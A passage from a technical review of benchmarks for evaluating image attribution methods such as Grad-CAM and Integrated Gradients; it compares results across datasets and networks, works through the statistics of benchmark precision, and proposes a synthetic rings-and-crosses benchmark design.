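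But a small part of the shape can reveal both. One corner of a filled triangle shows a sharp angle and a coloured interior, which is enough to rule out the other five classes. A network that relied on this corner could be as accurate as one that used the whole triangle. If the corner makes up a tenth of the triangle's area, a faithful map of the corner has a cosine similarity of 0.32, while an unfaithful map of the whole triangle gets 1.

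The background may also matter. Scenery visible inside an empty shape is evidence that the shape isn't filled, and the network may need the surroundings to find an outline in a crowded scene. The paper treats any attribution to the background as an error. Testing that assumption would require hiding parts of the shape or changing the background behind it, then measuring how the output changes.

### Rankings on other datasets

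Gevaert and colleagues found that results on one dataset often didn't hold on another. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT on 60–80% of the images by most metrics, though it takes more computation. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every metric. Results of the weight randomisation test also varied by dataset. XRAI, which scores regions using Integrated Gradients, passed on MNIST but failed on other datasets.

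However, the network changed along with the dataset, from a small CNN for MNIST to a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, so either change could have caused the reversal.

Klein and colleagues concluded the opposite, that rankings typically generalise well across datasets and networks. Their results appear to fall between the two conclusions. The average faithfulness ranks in their appendix correlate at 0.72 between ImageNet and the aerial photographs, but only at 0.49 between ImageNet and the retinal scans.

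The medical results in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, are also less clear than they look. The paper compares 11 methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets, using six metrics and three networks. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best average rank on ImageNet (2.67) and the worst on CT scans (7.78).

The CT ranking may be mostly chance. The average ranks on CT combine six metrics on three datasets, and they would have a standard deviation of about 0.75 if every metric ranked the methods at random. Their actual standard deviation is 0.85. On ImageNet, the standard deviation is 2.2, compared with 1.3 for random ranks, so some methods do tend to rank higher than others there. The study therefore shows that Grad-CAM's advantage on ImageNet didn't carry over to CT, but it gives little evidence that another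 method is better on CT.

### Rankings on other networks

The studies conflict on whether Grad-CAM ranks lower on transformers than on CNNs. In LATEC, it ranked third of 14 methods for faithfulness on CNNs but tied for ninth of 17 on the transformer. In Kowsar and colleagues' table, its average rank on ImageNet was slightly better on a transformer (2.17) than on ResNet-50 (2.67), though their text gives 3.33 for the transformer.

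Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, looked at this question in more detail, with 13 methods, eight networks and the same 1,000 ImageNet images throughout. They scored location twice, using the pointing game with boxes and the energy share with exact masks of the objects:

| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing game | Grad-CAM, energy share | VarGrad, energy share |
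|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The boxes are so large that a perfect pointing score means little. Across pairs of networks, the methods' pointing-game rankings had an average correlation of 0.35. Near-ties probably lower this figure, since eight of the 11 methods that work on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92 there. When six methods were ranked by energy share, the correlation was 0.82 between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, but −0.09 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2.

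Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT looks real, because it appears in both sizes of the network and on both measures. The architecture lets every position draw on the whole image, so the last layer's map may be correct and the error may come only from enlarging it. Consistent with this, Nishankar and colleagues found that activations were spread more evenly across positions in EfficientViT than in Swin-B, though they checked only 20 images.

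Software can also produce apparent differences between networks. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM had a Max-Sensitivity (the largest change in the map after slight changes to the image) of 1.94. When the team repeated the test on 100 images with different software and a different target layer, the value was 0.27.

Expected Gradients, the most consistent method in LATEC, isn't a safe choice everywhere either. Klein and colleagues recommend it partly because it had the best average rank for robustness, but it came first on three closely related metrics and sixth, seventh and ninth on the others. Nishankar and colleagues, who call it GradientSHAP, found it significantly less stable than RISE, which LATEC doesn't include.

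### Telling the causes apart

Rankings can differ because the metrics measure different properties, some metrics are noisy or flawed, or the methods work better on some networks than on others. A single table of scores is not enough to tell which of these is the cause.

Nishankar and colleagues' faithfulness correlation scores for individual images look like noise. They hid 20 random sets of 224 pixels per image, each less than half a per cent of the picture. The correlation between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$, and the standard deviation of the image scores was 0.22 to 0.25. A statistical test found no ranking of the methods that held across the eight networks (p = 0.57), but it could have given the same result if each network had its own genuine ranking. The average scores suggest some real differences. Averaging noise over 1,000 images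 should leave values within about 0.015 of zero, but the averages ranged from −0.072 to 0.085.

Repeating a test reveals how noisy it is. Gevaert and colleagues computed Sensitivity-n 100 times on the same images and found that it was much noisier on large images than a version that removes whole segments. Noise also limits how well two tests can agree. If $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$ are the correlations of each test with a repeat of itself, then

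$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_{11}\, r_{22}}$$

If each test correlates at only 0.5 with its own repeats, an observed correlation of 0.35 between the two tests corresponds to a true correlation of 0.7. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* borrows such reliability checks from psychological testing.

A reliable metric can still be wrong, so finding its flaws requires maps of known quality. Domeniconi and colleagues' trivial maps are the clearest example. AttributionLab's rank correlations between removal scores and a known answer serve the same purpose but are weaker evidence. If two metrics pass both kinds of check and still rank the same maps differently, they probably measure different properties.

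To show that the ranking depends on the architecture, a study would have to train several copies of each architecture, keep the metric, software and images fixed, and find that the ranking changes more between architectures than between copies. None of the three studies that compare architectures did this. Kowsar and colleagues included two networks with the same architecture but different training. ViT-Base learned from class labels, while CLIP learned to match images with captions. Grad-CAM's average rank on ImageNet was 2.17 for ViT-Base and 6.17 for CLIP. Training may therefore matter as much as architecture, but with only one network of each kind, the difference could also be specific to these two sets of weights.

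## What a controllable, large, label-free benchmark requires

The failures of existing tests suggest seven requirements for a better one. Researchers have stated several of them explicitly. Others are inferences from experiments and are marked as such.

### Changing one factor and checking that the network uses it

An experimenter needs to be able to change one factor, such as an object's colour, without changing the rest of the image. Otherwise a change in the output could have several causes. Schuessler and colleagues state this requirement for user studies, noting that an experimenter must control the background independently to test whether people notice that a network relies on it. An easy check is to render a scene twice with the same random seed and one changed setting, subtract the images, and look for unintended differences, such as a changed shadow.

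Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *FunnyNodules*, draw abstract grey shapes that resemble lung nodules. A formula turns six attributes, such as roundness and spikiness, into a score from 1 to 5, which the network has to predict. To see what a network has learned, they keep the seed and the other attributes fixed, vary one attribute $a$, and measure the average change in the prediction:

$$\Delta(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(x_{a=\max}) - f(x_{a=\min})\big]$$

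For spikiness, the formula implies a change of 1.4, and one network's prediction changed by 1.63.

The same experiment shows why the network's reliance on a planted feature has to be measured on the network itself. In the formula, an oval outline raises the score of a nodule without internal structure and lowers the score of a nodule with internal structure. The networks learned only the first half of this rule, although most of them were almost perfectly accurate when trained on 1,800 images. The accuracy measure counted predictions that were off by one as correct.

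Some benchmarks don't include a check that the network relies on the region treated as correct. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews 16 image benchmarks with artificial ground truth. One is Decoy MNIST, which adds a grey patch to the corner of each image of a handwritten digit. In the training images, the shade of the patch depends on the label, but the benchmark treats the digit as the correct region. If a network has learned to use the patch, a map that faithfully highlights the patch would be scored as wrong.

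Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that the ground truth should describe the model's behaviour rather than the process that generated the data. Yang and Kim tested their networks on images without the object. For an earlier dataset, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared planted values with LIME's explanations, which is a weaker check because it assumes that LIME is right.

### Removing evidence without leaving a trace

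Hesse and colleagues compare five evaluation protocols on four criteria: the network was trained on altered images like those in the test, the removed areas don't reveal the class, scores are comparable between networks, and the images are natural. Incremental deletion fails the first criterion. ROAR meets it, but its removed areas reveal the class. FunnyBirds fails only the last criterion. IDSDS meets all four, as the team designed it to.

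One could check that altered images stay within the training distribution by training a classifier to distinguish them from the generator's unaltered images. It should do no better than chance. This check is an inference, but it is stricter than measuring the accuracy of the classifier being explained, which can fall simply because evidence is missing.

Removed areas can't leak the class if their position doesn't depend on it, as in IDSDS. Hesse and colleagues warn that cutting along an object's outline can break this independence, because the hole has the object's shape. A renderer avoids this problem by drawing the scene behind the object, as long as the choice of what to remove doesn't depend on the class. If a benchmark leaves holes, a classifier trained on the masks alone should perform at chance.

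### Scores that worthless maps cannot win

In Klotz and colleagues' comparison, random maps beat every attribution method on one metric for two of the three datasets. A benchmark should therefore score random maps, constant maps, a central blob and an edge detector alongside the real methods. BAM would partly fail this check, because a fixed blob is the same with and without the functionless dog and so would get a perfect input independence rate.

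The evidence should vary in size, position and sign. Domeniconi and colleagues included very small shapes to challenge blurry maps. The need to vary position and sign is an inference. If the evidence is usually in the middle, a map that just highlights a central blob will score well, and if all of it supports the target class, the test can't detect a method that confuses evidence for the class with evidence against it. Separate scores for small and large objects, central and peripheral objects, and positive and negative evidence would reveal these weaknesses.

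Finally, scores should be comparable between networks, unlike areas under deletion curves. A simple test, again an inference, is to double all of a network's logits. This doesn't change which class the network predicts, so it shouldn't change the benchmark's scores.

### How many images, scenes and networks

Suppose a method's score varies between test images with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.3. The standard error, which is the typical error of the average over $n$ independent images, is

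$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This gives 0.013 for 500 images and 0.0013 for 50,000. If two methods were scored on separate sets of images, their averages would have to differ by about 0.037 with 500 images each, or 0.0037 with 50,000, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

Scoring both methods on the same images is much more efficient, because an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If their scores have a correlation of $r$ and the same standard deviation, the standard error of the difference is

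$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = s \sqrt{\frac{2(1 - r)}{n}}$$

With $r = 0.8$, a difference of 0.017 is enough at 500 images. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend paired comparisons. These papers are about language models, but their formulas apply to any average of scores.

In Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' experiment with bird silhouettes, DeepLIFT beat the plain gradient by only 0.002 on 470 images. Given the large standard deviations, an unpaired comparison would need around 370,000 images for this difference to equal two standard errors. A paired comparison would need about 3,700 if the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.99. Readers can't calculate the correlation from the published averages and standard deviations, so benchmark results should also include the scores for each image.

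These calculations assume independent images. Rendering 500 scenes from 100 viewpoints each also yields 50,000 images, but images of the same scene tend to get similar scores. If the correlation within a scene is 0.5, the 50,000 images give about as much precision as 990 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.0095 instead of 0.0013. Miller found the same effect in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error was three times as large as the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

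More images also can't compensate for having only one network. If results from retrained copies vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, the result from one copy has an error of about 0.02, however many images one uses. Averaging five copies reduces the error to about 0.009. Hesse and colleagues report that IDSDS rankings from different training seeds correlate at 0.996 or more, but every run fine-tuned the same pre-trained network. The FunnyBirds networks also started from weights trained on ImageNet. Networks trained from scratch might differ more.

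A benchmark's settings can also affect its results. On FunnyBirds, Hesse and colleagues found that using 2,500 test images instead of 500 changed the transformer's Input×Gradient score on one completeness test by 0.106. That is more than four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The software may have chosen a different threshold for what counts as an important part. A benchmark should fix such thresholds on separate images.

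The training set has to be large enough for the network to learn the rule and become familiar with the altered images. The size needed depends on the task. On FunnyNodules, ResNet-50 reached 82.8% accuracy with 100 training images and 100% with 500. FunnyBirds has 50,000 training images, but they have to cover 50 classes and every combination of missing parts. If the number of removed parts is equally likely to be any number from zero to five, only about 17 images show a given class with just one particular part missing.

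Large benchmarks take a lot of computing time. Hesse and colleagues estimate that RISE would need about 50 hours on a powerful GPU for 2,500 images, so 50,000 would take about six weeks. Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and Plataniotis argue for small benchmarks in *SVEA*. Theirs has 5,000 signals of 40 points each and a CNN with 13,960 parameters, small enough to train without a GPU. To score a method, they cut out the 12 points around the peak of each map and train a simple linear classifier on these segments. The classifier's accuracy was 66.4% with RISE and 65.1% with Integrated Gradients. With 1,000 test signals, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the difference is too small to show which method is better. Such a benchmark is useful for finding bugs quickly, but it gives little evidence about how attribution methods perform on ResNet-50.

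### Degrees of "label-free"

BAM needs no new annotation, but it inherits the outlines that people drew for MS-COCO, including their mistakes. In a rendered dataset, exact masks take only computing time, although Hesse and colleagues still had to model the 26 bird parts by hand. IDSDS needs no masks because it measures the effect of every patch, but it uses ImageNet's class labels for fine-tuning and for choosing the class that the map explains.

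Even when masks need no human annotation, someone has to decide what they should cover. *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks with a Synthetic Dataset* (2020) provides separate labels for the features that distinguish the classes and for the location of the object. Gallée and colleagues assume that the whole nodule matters for its size and brightness. Lee and colleagues widen their masks by three pixels so that a method gets credit for highlighting edges. These decisions can change the scores as much as an annotator's outline can, but they are explicit and apply equally to every image.

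### How existing benchmarks compare

Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart found that most of the 16 proposals do not analyse earlier ones, which may be why the same weaknesses recur. In the table, "not needed" means the main score uses only unaltered images. The training, leakage and comparability entries for FunnyBirds and IDSDS come from Hesse and colleagues, and the rest are judgments based on the published designs.

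| Benchmark | One factor at a time | Reliance measured on the network | Network trained on altered images | No leakage | Trivial maps score badly | Evidence varies in | Comparable between networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAM | Partly | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | On two of three scores | Size, position | Partly |
| CLEVR-XAI | Not used | No | Not needed | Not needed | Partly | Size, position | Yes |
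| XAI-TRIS | Not used | No | Not needed | Not needed | Not on every task | Position | Yes |
| Two4Two | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No heatmap score | Position | No heatmap score |
| FunnyBirds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Size, position | Yes |
| AttributionLab | Yes | Known from the weights | Not needed | Not needed | Partly | Size, sign | No |
| IDSDS | Patches only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untested | Not controlled | Yes |

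FunnyBirds comes closest to meeting all seven requirements. Its main gap is that it doesn't deliberately vary evidence against a class. IDSDS is "untested" on trivial maps because its ranking of 23 methods doesn't include a central blob, which might score well above zero on photographs.

### A small benchmark from start to finish

The following hypothetical design meets all seven requirements. It borrows re-rendering from FunnyBirds, fixed seeds from FunnyNodules and the use of two tasks from BAM. The label rule, the numbers and the score are new.

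The generator draws images of 224 × 224 pixels with five non-overlapping places for objects: two for rings, two for crosses and one for a square. Each object appears independently with probability 1/2. The label is "rings" if there are more rings than crosses and "crosses" if there are fewer. Ties, which make up 37.5% of the images, get a random label. All 32 combinations of objects are equally likely, so removing an object always produces an image that the generator was equally likely to draw.

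Each object has a random size between 12 and 64 pixels and a random position, rotation and colour, all independent of the label. The smallest objects are much narrower than a Grad-CAM cell on ResNet-50. The background is noise, a computer-generated texture or an unlabelled photograph.

The benchmark has 50,000 scenes for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, with no shared backgrounds. Every test scene has a square and three other objects, either two rings and a cross or two crosses and a ring. The program renders each test scene with every subset of its four objects, which gives 16 images. The experimenter trains five copies of each of three architectures from scratch to compare rings with crosses, and another five of each to detect the square. Running all 30 networks on these images takes 4.8 million forward passes, as many as RISE with 8,000 masks needs for 600 images.

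The first check is that the network correctly classifies at least 98% of images without a tie, for small objects as well as large ones. The next is how much the network relies on each factor. Let $d$ be the logit for "rings" minus the logit for "crosses". Removing a ring should lower $d$, removing a cross should raise it, and removing the square or replacing the background should hardly change it. If replacing the background changes $d$ a lot, the network is using the background, so attribution to the background doesn't count as an error.

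The ground truth for object $j$ is its measured effect on the network:

$$g_j = d(x) - d(x \text{ without } j)$$

The 16 versions of each scene also give exact Shapley values for the objects. Scoring the maps against both shows whether a ranking depends on the definition of a contribution, which single deletions alone can't do. With $a_j$ for the total attribution inside the object's mask, widened by three pixels, the score is

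$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j a_j g_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}}$$

Suppose a large ring, a small ring, a cross and the square have effects of 2, 1, −2 and 0, and the map assigns them 3, 1, −1 and 0. The score is 9/(3.32 × 3) = 0.90. Doubling the logits or the attributions does not change the score.

The experimenter then computes a second map for −$d$ to explain why the network would predict "crosses", scores it against −$g$, and averages the two scores. Any map that ignores the target class, such as a constant map, a central blob or an edge detector, gets exactly zero because its two scores cancel. Random maps average zero. Methods that show only positive evidence can reach about 0.70 if the rings and crosses have equally strong effects, so they need a separate ranking. The score ignores attribution outside the masks, so the share that falls there should be reported next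 to it.

Two more controls are useful. Maps from networks that detect the square should score close to zero against the effects measured on a network that compares rings and crosses. A map built from the measured effects themselves should score 1 if the software works correctly.

With a standard deviation of 0.3 between scenes, 10,000 scenes give a standard error of 0.003. If the standard deviation between retrained copies is 0.02, five copies give a standard error of about 0.009, which is three times as large. Training more copies would therefore improve this benchmark more than rendering more scenes.

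### Realism against control

Images of rings and crosses differ greatly from photographs of dogs, and Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023) object that synthetic datasets offer limited guarantees for more realistic settings. More photo-realistic versions of FunnyBirds did give similar results, which Hesse and colleagues attribute to the networks learning to ignore the distractions. But they publish no figures for these versions, so it is hard to judge how closely the rankings agreed, and the birds were still cartoons with five separable parts.

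In their later work, Integrated Gradients did better with a zero baseline on FunnyBirds but with a random-noise baseline on ImageNet, so choosing the baseline on the synthetic birds would have meant using the worse one for photographs. The images may not be the only cause, because the tests also differ in what they remove, bird parts on FunnyBirds and square patches on ImageNet.

More realistic components don't necessarily make a realistic image. Schuessler and colleagues complain that BAM's composites look artificial, and that a dog placed at random in a bamboo forest might confuse participants in a user study. Gallée and colleagues don't aim for realism, and consider it an advantage that their generator needs no real data and inherits no bias from it.

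Hesse and colleagues recommend using FunnyBirds for control and a second benchmark for natural images. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also see synthetic results as a complement to evaluation in real applications. The design with rings and crosses uses the same objects on noise, textures and photographs, so it could help measure how much realism matters. If the ranking of the methods changes more between these backgrounds than between retrained copies, there is little reason to expect it to hold for ordinary photographs. If the ranking stays the same, IDSDS on ImageNet would be a sensible next test.
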